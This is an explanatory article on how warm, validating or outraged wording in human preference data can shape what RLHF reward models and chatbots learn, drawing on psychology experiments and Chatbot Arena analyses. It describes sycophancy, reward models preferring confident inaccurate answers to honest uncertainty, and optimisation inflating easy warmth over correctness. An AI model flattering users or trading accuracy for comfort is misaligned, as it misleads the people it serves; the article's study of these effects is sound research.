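# How emotionally charged wording in preference data shapes the values reward models learn

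## How could the tone of an answer end up in a model's values?

A chatbot starts as a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Predicting internet text is a different task from helping someone with a question, so developers train the model further, and much of this training has relied on people's choices. A person reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. The developer collects many thousands of these picks and trains on them. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

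The usual reason for asking people to choose between answers, rather than write good ones for the model to copy, is that both people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one (Lambert, *Preference Data*). Choices can also capture qualities that automatic checks cannot. A program can check a sum, but it cannot decide which of two poems is better or, in an example from Lambert's *Lecture 8*, which tone is kinder.

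On questions like these, the reader's reaction is the only measure available. Readers may like the advice in an answer, but they may also enjoy the comfort, praise or cheerfulness that comes with it. If the comfort affects their choices, a model that learns from those choices will learn to supply comfort, perhaps when the same people, on reflection, would rather have had the plain facts.

### From choices to a score

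Two early projects show how developers collect such choices, which researchers call preference data. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers to each prompt (the user's request), as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A single ranking provides many comparisons, since four answers form six pairs and nine form 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues had paid crowdworkers hold their own conversations with a model and choose between two replies at every turn, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The interface recorded how strongly workers preferred the chosen reply, but the team dropped the weakest preferences and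 counted all the others equally.

Anyone who makes such choices is an annotator, including an ordinary user who clicks on one of two replies in a chat window. Developers also prompt language models, called LLM judges, to compare answers in a person's place. Lambert notes that the exact mix of human and AI choices behind the latest models is unknown. In either case, the training data contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice.

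The next step is to fit a reward model to these records. This is usually a language model whose final layer, the one that predicts words, the developer has replaced with a layer that outputs a single number. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how much people would prefer that answer. The standard way to fit it uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

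P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt. P is the probability that an annotator picks A over B, and r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for them. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) with e ≈ 2.718, turns the gap between the scores, z = r(A) − r(B), into that probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%.

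The reward model's prediction depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would change no prediction, so a score means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues describe the gap as the "log odds" of the choice, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the annotator picks A and the chance that the annotator picks B.

Training penalises the reward model for bad predictions. For each pair of answers, the penalty is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset. If the chosen answer already leads by two points, the penalty is about 0.13. If it trails by two points, the penalty is about 2.13, so most of the learning comes from confident mistakes. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model fitted to their helpfulness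 comparisons was very well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities matched how often annotators chose each answer. But calibration measures only how well the model predicts those choices, whatever the annotators' reasons for making them.

### From the score to the chatbot

The language model the developer wants to improve is called the policy. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Over many rounds, the policy drifts towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those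 it learned from, and because the policy may otherwise end up repeating a few high-scoring answers.

The same paper introduced direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. For each recorded pair, the algorithm makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the starting model. It puts more weight on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues showed mathematically that this method pursues the same goal as training a reward model first, with the policy itself acting as the reward model. Any leaning in the choices can therefore reach the chatbot with or without a separate reward model.

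A reward model's "values" here are the patterns in what it scores up or down, and the term doesn't imply that the model has feelings or beliefs. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe reward models as "the most direct and explicit encoding of human values in AI systems". To examine those values, they had each of ten reward models score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A small model built on Google's Gemma scored "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top.

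Reward models learn the values of a narrower group than the phrase "human values" suggests. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method aligns a model to "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. The single score also combines many things. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among them, along with the annotator's psychology and culture, and we can't tell from a high score which of these produced it.

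### One question, three answers

Suppose a user writes, "I cooked a big pot of rice for my family last night and forgot it on the counter until this morning. It smells fine and I feel awful about wasting it. Can I reheat it for lunch?" Here are three possible answers.

| Answer | Wording | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "No, throw it away. Rice that sits out overnight can grow bacteria that make a toxin, and reheating does not destroy the toxin. Next time, refrigerate it within an hour." | Discard the rice (right) |
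| Warm | "Oh, I'm sorry, that's so disappointing after you cooked for everyone. It does need to go, though. Rice that sits out overnight can grow bacteria that make a toxin, and reheating does not destroy the toxin. Next time, refrigerate it within an hour. Your family is lucky to have you looking after them." | Discard the rice (right) |
| Warm but wrong | "Oh, please don't feel awful, anyone could have done that, and it's lovely that you hate to waste food. If it smells fine, it is fine. Heat it until it steams all the way through, and the heat will take care of any bacteria. Enjoy your lunch together!" | Eat the rice (wrong) |

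An answer's substance is what it claims, recommends or does, and it would stay the same if the answer were rewritten in another tone. Affective tone is the emotion that the wording expresses. The plain and warm answers have the same substance but differ in affective tone. The warm-but-wrong answer has a similar tone to the warm one but contradicts its substance.

Warmth is wording that conveys friendliness, care or empathy towards the reader. It is easy to confuse with valence, which is how positive or negative a feeling or its expression is. "I'm sorry, that's so disappointing" is warm, though it names a negative feeling, while an advertising jingle can be very positive without showing care for anyone. Moral outrage is anger or disgust at a perceived moral wrong. A fourth answer might add, "It is a disgrace that rice companies don't print this on the packet." That sentence has a strongly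 negative valence, but a reader who shares the anger may still feel that the writer is on their side.

The example is less clear-cut than the definitions. The warm answer is 53 words long and the plain one is 30, so an annotator who picked the warm one might just prefer longer answers. An experimenter would have to match the lengths to rule this out. A user who feels awful may also have good reason to want comfort, which raises the question of when tone is a legitimate part of quality.

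We can apply the formula to the trio using made-up numbers. Suppose annotators pick the warm answer over the plain one 60% of the time. The reward model then learns a bonus of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, for warmth and whatever comes with it, such as length. Suppose also that annotators pick the correct answer over an equally warm but wrong one 70% of the time. The bonus for correctness is then about 0.85 points. If the two bonuses simply add up, the plain, correct answer scores 0.44 points higher than the warm but wrong one, and the formula predicts that annotators will choose it about 61% of the time.

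How much a taste for warmth matters depends on how well annotators can judge the substance. If they check facts less carefully, so that the correct answer wins only 55% of the time at equal warmth, correctness is worth 0.20 points. The warm but wrong answer then leads the plain, correct one by 0.20 points and wins about 55% of their comparisons, although the annotators' taste for warmth has not changed.

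### Four places where tone can enter

Tone can enter the data through the candidate answers, before anyone chooses between them. Annotators can pick only from the answers they are shown, and Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives. If a model writes warmly when it has the right answer and curtly when it is guessing, most of the correct answers in the dataset will be warm. A reward model could then predict the choices fairly well by scoring warmth, even if every annotator cared only about correctness. Warmth would be a spurious feature, a property that predicts people's choices without being what they meant to reward. The candidates also reflect the habits of whoever trained the model that wrote them. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models already trained on answers the contractors had written, so the contractors' writing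 style had probably shaped the answers they later ranked.

The more obvious route is through the annotator's reaction. Bai and colleagues largely let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. They told the workers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. The resulting reward models had a similar weakness. In the worst case the team found, the model strongly favoured a detailed, confident and subtly inaccurate account of US presidential elections over an honest "I don't know". Neither failure involves warmth, but both show that an appealing answer can win when its faults take effort to find. The warm-but-wrong answer would need the same conditions to win.

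It may also matter whom the answer addresses. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged replies to their own messages, so any comfort or flattery was directed at them. The InstructGPT contractors mostly ranked replies to prompts that other people had written. Lambert mentions that it is an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, because of the risk of sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

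A third source is the reward model's starting weights, which come from a language model and carry leanings from its earlier training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Gemma with others built on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher than the Llama-based models did, and ranked words about achievement, such as "success", lower. The difference appeared even when the preference data and the training procedure were identical. This is evidence that leanings carry over in general, but only a hint that a leaning towards warm tone would, because scoring "love" highly as an answer is different from scoring affectionate wording highly.

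The last stage, optimisation, trains the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model rewards both warmth and correctness, warmth is the easier way to raise the score, because a sympathetic opening can be added whatever the subject, while a correct answer requires knowledge of it. A slight bonus for warmth in the annotators' choices can therefore grow in the finished chatbot. Direct preference optimisation produces no separate reward score, so a researcher has to infer the bonus from how far training has shifted the policy's probabilities from those of the model it started from.

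## Why would people judge an answer by how it makes them feel?

Feelings are often good evidence. If a meeting with a new doctor leaves you uneasy, the unease may come from something real, such as a question the doctor dodged, even if you can't say what it was. In the early 1980s the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people rely on feelings in this way for many kinds of judgement. Their theory is called affect-as-information ("affect" is psychologists' word for feeling). Their paper *Mood as Information* (2003) explains that when people evaluate something, they implicitly ask themselves, "How do I feel about this?" and treat the feeling as information about it.

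Judging by feeling goes wrong when the feeling comes from something other than what is being judged. People assume by default that whatever comes to mind is relevant to what they are thinking about, so they can mistake a low mood caused by the weather for dissatisfaction with their job. An annotator could make a related mistake with the question about leftover rice, by feeling some relief on reading "please don't feel awful" and taking that relief as a sign that the advice is sound.

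### The soundproof room and the rainy day

The main rival explanation at the time was that a good mood brings happy events to mind, and people then judge their lives by those events. Schwarz and Clore looked for a prediction that would separate the two accounts. If people rely on these memories, it shouldn't matter where they think their mood came from. But if they treat the mood itself as evidence, it should lose its influence once they attribute it to something irrelevant.

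In the first of two tests in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), 61 undergraduates sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room, wrote a vivid description of a recent happy or sad event, and then answered questions about their satisfaction with life. The experimenters told some students that the room had made earlier participants tense and depressed, told others that it had made people elated, and told a control group nothing. Students who had described a sad event reported less satisfaction with their lives, but the sad event made little difference to those who had been told the room was depressing and could blame it for their mood.

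For the second test, interviewers telephoned 84 students, either on the first sunny days of spring or on rainy days during a later spell of low cloud. The interviewers pretended to be calling from out of town. Before asking about life satisfaction, they said nothing about the weather to some students, asked others in passing how the weather was "down there", and told a third group that the study was about weather and mood. Students reported lower satisfaction on rainy days, but only if the interviewer had not mentioned the weather. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts the effect at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale.

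In both experiments, only the bad moods lost their influence in this way. Schwarz and Clore's explanation was that most people feel mildly good most of the time, so they look for a reason when they feel bad but not when they feel good. Warm answers produce mostly pleasant feelings, and these experiments give little reason to expect annotators to discount those feelings, even if someone points out where they came from.

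### Feelings about the answer and feelings from elsewhere

Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) distinguish incidental affect, which is unrelated to the judgement being made, from integral affect, which is part of how a person thinks of what they are judging. An annotator's irritation after a bad night's sleep is incidental. If an answer about whether some rice is safe to eat is warmly worded, the comfort it gives is integral to the answer, since the wording is part of what the annotator is choosing, but incidental to whether the rice is safe.

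An incidental mood affects a choice between two answers less easily than it affects how someone rates their life. If a sunny morning makes everything an annotator reads seem better by the same small amount, the gap between the two answers' scores stays the same, and so does the probability of choosing each. A mood can alter the choice only by changing what the annotator wants from an answer, for instance by making comfort more attractive. A feeling that only one answer produces can alter the choice directly.

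A good mood can also make people judge something less favourably, and a bad mood more favourably. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, by Västfjäll and colleagues, reviews an experiment in which people liked funny film clips more after a film that had put them in a bad mood than after one that had put them in a good mood. In another, people in a pleasant room rated their lives as better but their own housing as worse, presumably because it compared poorly with the room. Likewise, an annotator might find a plain answer colder beside an effusive one than on its own.

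### How well the mood studies have held up

The 1983 experiments had only about 10 to 14 people in each condition, which was normal for the field. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, cites a review in which studies of mood and life satisfaction averaged 11 people per condition. The effects in these studies were also suspiciously large. Psychologists often express an effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals' scores vary. The published effects of mood procedures on life satisfaction typically ran from d = 1 to d = 2.5, at least as large as their usual effect on mood itself. If a procedure changes the judgement by changing mood, its effect on the judgement should be smaller than its effect on mood.

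In 2017, a team led by Yap and including Lucas published nine new tests with five to ten times as many participants as the originals. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from chance. The pooled estimate was about d = 0.15, less than a tenth of the original average. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the good-mood group would report higher satisfaction than a randomly chosen person from the bad-mood group about 54% of the time. At d = 1.5, the figure would be about 86%.

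The weather effect fared worse. Researchers found essentially no effect in an Australian survey with 90,000 observations, and Lucas and a colleague found none in a sample of almost a million Americans. Schwarz and Clore had picked days with especially striking weather, so Simonsohn considered whether these surveys were a fair test. However, the original effect came from the rainy days, which followed other rainy days and so weren't unusual, and the American study found no larger effect on days with unseasonable weather. The original effect was also implausibly big, larger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who had married in the past year and people who had lost a spouse.

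Simonsohn does not conclude that affect-as-information is wrong. Schwarz had pointed out to him that the 1983 study was about how people explain their moods, and that the later surveys never measured mood. That is a reasonable defence of the theory. But the theory's distinctive prediction is that the effect fades once people notice the source of their mood, and weather is a poor way to test this because it doesn't reliably produce the effect.

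Results for other judgements are mixed. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* (2021) describes experiments in which putting people in good or bad moods changed their reports about work, health and personality little or not at all. Job satisfaction was a possible exception, but with so many questions, a few differences could arise by chance. *How Often Does Currently Felt Emotion Predict Social Behavior and Judgment?*, a meta-analysis of many studies, reached a similarly sceptical conclusion about emotions in general. Only 22% of the tests of whether a current emotion affected behaviour or judgement were statistically significant. This is a crude measure because small studies often miss real effects, but the figure is low for an effect that many psychologists took for granted.

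Consumer research gives the theory more support. *When Does Affect Influence Consumer Judgement?* (Puccinelli, 2021) describes a meta-analysis of 90 experiments with 212 effects. On average, people whom the experimenters had made to feel good gave better evaluations. The effect was roughly d = 0.35, midway between the conventional values for small and medium. A combination of affect-as-information and mental shortcuts explained the results better than the memory account did. The effect was stronger when the source of the feeling was partly connected to the thing people were evaluating ("semi-integral").

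An advertisement can evoke feelings through things that don't affect the product's quality, such as the music in a shampoo advert. Pham, Geuens and De Pelsmaker (2013) cite an earlier meta-analysis in which the feelings an advert evoked correlated with ratings of the brand at about 0.35 to 0.40, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some of that correlation may run the other way, since people who already like a brand probably enjoy its adverts more. Adverts are still a closer parallel to chatbot answers than the weather is, because warm wording, like an advert's music, comes from the source being judged but doesn't indicate whether the advice is right.

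### Disgust and moral judgement

Research on disgust followed much the same course as research on mood. In 2011 Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water, and asked them to rate the wrongness of acts such as eating one's dead dog or taking bribes while condemning corruption. People who had the bitter drink gave much harsher ratings than those who had water (d = 1.09). The result suggested that a bad taste could make people's moral judgments harsher.

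*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in 11 samples. The pooled effects were smaller than the original ones, some pointed in the opposite direction, and none was clearly different from zero. In one additional analysis, the bitter drink produced harsher judgements than water, but not than fruit punch. An earlier meta-analysis, *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015), pooled 50 studies that had induced disgust in various ways and found a small effect (d = 0.11). The effect vanished (d = −0.01) after a correction for positive results being published more often than negative ones.

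All of this concerns disgust from a source unrelated to the act being judged. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* separates the idea that disgust amplifies moral judgements from the ideas that wrongdoing elicits emotion and that emotion can make an innocent act seem wrong. The failed drink studies count against amplification, but not against the idea that wrongdoing elicits emotion, such as anger about a politician's bribes. They also don't show how readers respond to an answer that expresses outrage, because the readers' feelings would come from the answer they are judging.

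### A warm teacher and an empty lecture

Some experiments on teaching come closer to the annotator's task. In *The Halo Effect* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed 118 students one of two videotaped interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm and friendly in one and cold and distant in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. This is the halo effect, in which a general impression of a person affects judgements of their separate qualities.

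The students did not notice the influence. Those who had seen the cold version believed the reverse, that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him. If annotators are like these students, asking them to explain their choices won't reliably reveal a preference for warmth, and asking for separate ratings of accuracy and tone won't necessarily keep the two judgments independent. The comparison is limited, though, because whether an accent is pleasant is a matter of taste and the students had nothing to check their impressions against, while an annotator can look up facts such as how long cooked rice keeps.

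The best-known case of style outweighing content is the "Dr Fox" lecture, described in *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973). Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Myron Fox, an expert on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and coached him to give a charming, humorous lecture full of double talk, invented words and contradictions. The 55 educators and mental-health professionals who saw it, live or on film, rated it mostly favourably. But the study had no comparison lecture with good content or a dull speaker, so it couldn't show how much of the approval was due to his delivery.

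Later experiments varied a lecturer's expressiveness and the amount of content separately. Abrami, Leventhal and Perry pooled these studies in *Educational Seduction* (1982). Expressiveness had a substantial effect on students' ratings but a small one on their test results, and the reverse was true for content. Training a lecturer on those ratings would therefore mostly make the lecturer more expressive.

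People can rate a lecture highly without being fooled by it. When Peer and Babad showed the original film to new groups of students in 2014, the students rated the lecture highly but, when asked directly, said they had not learned much from it. So the wording of the question may matter a great deal. Annotators may be more likely to count their enjoyment when asked "Which answer do you prefer?" than when asked "Which answer would leave the user better informed?"

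Paul Slovic and other risk perception researchers found a similar spillover in judgements about technologies. They call it the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people rely on their overall liking or dislike of something instead of weighing its merits. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson gave people information about only the benefits or only the risks of a technology such as nuclear power. People who read that its benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of its risks, although they had learned nothing new about them.

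### When annotators would lean on their feelings

The same paper contains some of the best evidence that people rely more on a general feeling when they are hurried. People tend to think that beneficial technologies are safe and risky ones are useless, and Finucane and colleagues found that this tendency grew stronger under time pressure. Annotators who rush through comparisons might likewise judge a likeable answer by their general feeling about it.

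Fatigue and boredom probably have a similar effect, but the evidence is less direct. Schwarz and Clore describe experiments on a different kind of feeling, how easily examples come to mind. People with little motivation to think a question through relied on that feeling, while more motivated people relied on the examples themselves. But Puccinelli reports that feelings affected consumers' evaluations more when the consumers were more involved in the task, and when the task was simpler. So careless annotators aren't necessarily the ones who rely most on their feelings. A user who is upset about a real problem, for example, is highly involved when choosing between two replies to it.

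A pleasant feeling might also make the reader less critical. Later experiments found that sad participants engaged with the arguments in a persuasive message much more than happy participants did, although Schwarz and Clore had expected low moods to distract people from other tasks. A flattering first sentence might therefore make people scrutinize the rest of the answer less. However, the experiments manipulated people's moods beforehand, not the tone of the message, and Schwarz and Clore admit that this side of their work has been more controversial than the basic theory.

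Haste, or the lack of a known right answer, could also make warm answers win more often without making annotators more emotional. In the rice example, the warm but wrong answer won more often because annotators checked the facts less carefully. An experimenter could test whether haste makes people more emotional by rushing annotators through some pairs that differ only in tone and others that differ only in accuracy. If warm answers won no more often than usual but correct answers won less often, haste would only have made the annotators check the facts less carefully.

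### Why hiring more annotators may not help

Developers can reduce the effect of annotators' moods by collecting choices from many people. This works if the errors are independent and have no common direction. One person may be irritable and another sentimental, but over thousands of comparisons the effects of their moods roughly cancel.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, ask what would happen if the errors did have a common direction. They suggest that long exposure to distressing material, under pressure and with little support, could gradually change what annotators reward. Strained annotators might come to favour answers that immediately acknowledge feelings, offer unconditional validation, mirror the user's emotions and put off practical advice. They call a sustained change in the annotator's condition a "rater state shift". Their proposal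 is still a hypothesis, with no data yet.

The arithmetic is simple. Let p₀ be the probability that an annotator in a normal state prefers a particular answer, f the fraction of choices that come from annotators in the shifted state, and δ the amount by which that state changes the probability. The average probability in the data is then

p̄ = p₀ + fδ

Suppose annotators would normally split evenly between a validating answer and a practical one. If a fifth of the choices come from strained annotators, and strain raises the validating answer's chances by 15 percentage points, that answer will win 53% of the time. If these proportions stay the same, adding annotators brings the measured figure closer to 53%, not 50%. A reward model that fits these choices exactly scores the validating answer log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12 points, higher than the practical one.

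This shift is easily confused with correlation between annotators, which causes a different problem. People who work for the same contractor, on the same schedule and with the same material may make similar errors, so each additional person provides less new information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey statistics, in which the effective sample size is the actual size divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of people in each group and ρ measures how alike their judgements are. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 20.9 and the effective sample size is only about 48.

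The average shift in the example is three points whatever the value of ρ, but correlation makes it much harder to detect. If 1,000 independent annotators each make one choice, chance typically moves the observed percentage by about 1.6 points. With an effective sample of 48, chance moves it by about 7 points, enough to hide the shift. The usual checks wouldn't expose it either, because annotators who share a bias agree with one another, and a reward model that has learned the bias will do well when developers test it on more choices by the same people.

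Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that all of these numbers are illustrative. The mood experiments suggest that a shift of 15 points is rather large. If strain moved annotators' leanings by 0.15 standard deviations, about the size of the pooled effect of mood on life satisfaction, a 50–50 choice would become roughly 56–44. If this affected a fifth of the choices, the average would move by 1.2 points and the reward model's score by about 0.05. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, with much less from people who compare chatbot answers.

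The hypothesis makes five predictions. One is about the annotators themselves, whose preference for validating answers should grow with their cumulative exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires records that companies keep private. The other four are about finished models. The validating style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and near normal on factual ones, whereas general training for a warm tone would raise warmth on all prompts. Models trained on preferences from workforces with different working conditions should differ most on distressing prompts. Affected models should offer more validation relative to how much they redirect users towards practical help, and should respond to ambiguous messages about suicide with supportive conversation more often than with a formulaic refusal.

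A developer could produce any of these patterns on purpose, so finding them in a model wouldn't show that stressed annotators caused them, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept. Their planned pilot will run 200 prompts through three successive training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available model, to test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. Establishing the cause would take annotators' own records or a controlled experiment comparing people's choices under stress and under neutral conditions.

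The point about averaging holds with or without stress. If most people simply like warm wording, f is close to 1, and adding annotators will only measure that taste more precisely.

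## Do people comparing AI answers prefer emotionally positive ones?

The psychology experiments give some reason to expect that people prefer warm answers, but the participants weren't choosing between AI answers. Several research teams have looked for this preference in large public records of such choices.

One source is Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, the organisation behind the site (now called Arena), ranks models by these votes. By April 2025, recent models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. Chen, Chiang and colleagues examined whether this was winning them votes in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

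They prompted Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone of the chatbot's replies in each conversation, and to ignore the user's messages and how cheerful or grim the subject was. The five labels ran from "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic, highly encouraging) through "neutral" (calm, factual) to "very negative" (angry, sarcastic, strongly dismissive). This scale mixes valence with warmth and excitement, so a sympathetic reply such as "I'm sorry, that's so disappointing" has no obvious place on it.

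People preferred very positive answers to neutral ones 64% of the time and to negative ones 78% of the time. They preferred less strongly positive answers to neutral ones 59% of the time. The only exception was very negative answers, which narrowly beat neutral ones, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

### Why the adjusted effect is so much smaller

These win rates compare answers that differ in much more than tone. To separate the influences, Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, an extended version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

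P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …)

Here s_A and s_B are the general strengths of the two models that wrote the answers. Each d is the difference between the answers on one feature, such as length, and its coefficient c measures how much that feature helps. The team fitted the formula once with all the features and once with only emojis and tone.

| Feature | Coefficient, all features | Coefficient, emojis and tone only |
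|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | – |
| Number of emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

With all the features included, a very positive tone adds about 0.054 points (0.0285 + 0.0258) compared with a neutral one. Chen and colleagues don't state the units of their coefficients. If each label counts as present or absent, the formula predicts that a very positive answer will beat a neutral one about 51% of the time when everything else is equal. If they scaled each feature by how much it varies, as analysts often do, changing a label would have a somewhat larger effect, but the prediction would probably still be only 52% or 53%.

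Most of the fall from 64% seems to come from accounting for which model wrote each answer. For example, a strong model might always write cheerfully and a weak one always neutrally. If the strong model wins 70% of the time because its answers are more useful, cheerful answers will also win 70% of the time, even if nobody cares about cheerfulness. The regression estimates a strength for each model, so it doesn't attribute those wins to cheerfulness.

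Length and formatting account for a smaller part of the fall. Without controls for them, the gap between very positive and neutral answers is about 0.088 points, or a win rate of about 52%. Adding those controls shrinks the gap by more than a third, presumably because enthusiastic answers tend to be longer and more heavily formatted.

The adjustment can also remove some of the real effect of tone. If the strong model in the example won *because* it was cheerful, the regression would still count its wins as general strength, since it can detect an effect of tone only when a model's tone varies between answers. So the raw 64% probably overstates the effect of tone, and the adjusted figure may understate it.

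Interpreting the 78% win rate over negative answers requires particular caution because the "negative" label includes replies that are "slightly dismissive". A chatbot that dismisses a request has usually failed to help with it, so users who voted against such a reply may have been reacting to the lack of help rather than the tone.

Chen and colleagues call their analysis observational and note that positive answers may also be better answers. They give no sample size or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how precise the small coefficients are.

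They planned to add this adjustment, called sentiment control, to every category of the leaderboard, but there is no sign that they did. In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena states that it has logged all changes to its ranking method since July 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists no such addition up to late October 2026, though it would not cover a change made in May or June 2025. Arena has corrected for other biases, including a tendency in some votes to favour the answer on the left. It also found that the effects of style differ between web search and ordinary chat.

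### Letting the answers suggest the features

Chen and colleagues chose their tone labels in advance, so they could measure only the differences they had thought of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a method that first finds differences between answers, then tests which ones predict people's choices. They applied it to seven preference datasets after filtering out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths questions.

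The method starts with an embedding of each answer, which is a list of numbers (here 1,536). A language model produces these so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's gives a list that represents how the two answers differ.

The team then trained a sparse autoencoder on these lists. This is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each list from only a few features. For each dataset, it had 32 features available and used about four per pair. Because it uses so few at a time, each feature tends to capture one recurring kind of difference, such as one answer having emojis and the other having none. A feature's value is positive if the first answer has more of it and negative if the second does.

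At this stage the features are numbers without descriptions. To describe a feature, GPT-5 read five pairs in which it was especially strong and wrote a short account of how the answers differed. A smaller model then applied that description to 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues kept the feature only if the smaller model's labels matched the feature's values better than chance would explain.

Only the last step uses people's choices. It is a logistic regression that predicts the choice from a feature while holding the difference in length constant. Movva and colleagues report the effect as an answer's predicted win rate when it has more of the feature than the other answer, minus its predicted win rate when it has less. An effect of +12 percentage points means the answer wins roughly 56% of the time when it has more of the feature and 44% when it has less. The raw 64% from LMArena would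 be about +28 on this scale.

On average, the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 93% for Chatbot Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, the public dataset from the Anthropic project that Bai and colleagues described. These simple features therefore explain Arena votes fairly well but miss most of what predicts Anthropic crowdworkers' choices.

None of the 22 features that the method found and named on Arena was about cheerfulness or warmth. The largest effects were for refusing the request (−31 points), cautious and noncommittal framing (−21), and formatting such as headings and lists (+19). Answers that skipped pleasantries and went straight to the content, another of the features, did slightly better (+5). But only seven of the 22 features had statistically significant effects, so a difference of that size is weak evidence.

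Features related to tone were more common in the other datasets. PRISM contains conversations with many models about values and contentious subjects. Community Alignment also has conversations about values, but one model wrote all the answers. The Reddit data consists of comments people wrote, with other users' upvotes used in place of an annotator's choice.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) |
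|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Uses a neutral, formal tone and avoids partisan language | +9 |
| PRISM | Offers generic emotional support instead of practical advice | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and leaves out social criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Focuses on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −5 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
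| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Uses a neutral tone without profanity | +14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses affirmation or good wishes | 0 |

The positive results in this table don't separate tone from content. An answer that leaves out social criticism differs in content as well as tone, so the 12-point advantage on Community Alignment might reflect annotators' impatience with criticism they hadn't asked for. On the same dataset, answers that gave concrete, practical suggestions without turning the question into an ethical or political one gained 36 points. The Reddit feature combines encouragement with anecdotes, and its 10-point advantage could come mostly from the anecdotes.

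### One tone, opposite results

Each dataset had its own set of features, so Movva and colleagues then compared the datasets directly using some of the more general features. They took 10,000 random pairs of answers from each dataset and had a language model judge which answer in each pair showed each feature more.

Arena voters strongly favoured an informal tone. PRISM annotators disliked it, and this was the largest effect of any feature tested on that dataset. Flippant jokes raised an answer's predicted win rate on Arena and Reddit and lowered it on HH-RLHF. Reddit users also favoured comments that were critical and emphasised negative consequences, while Community Alignment annotators disliked answers with these traits.

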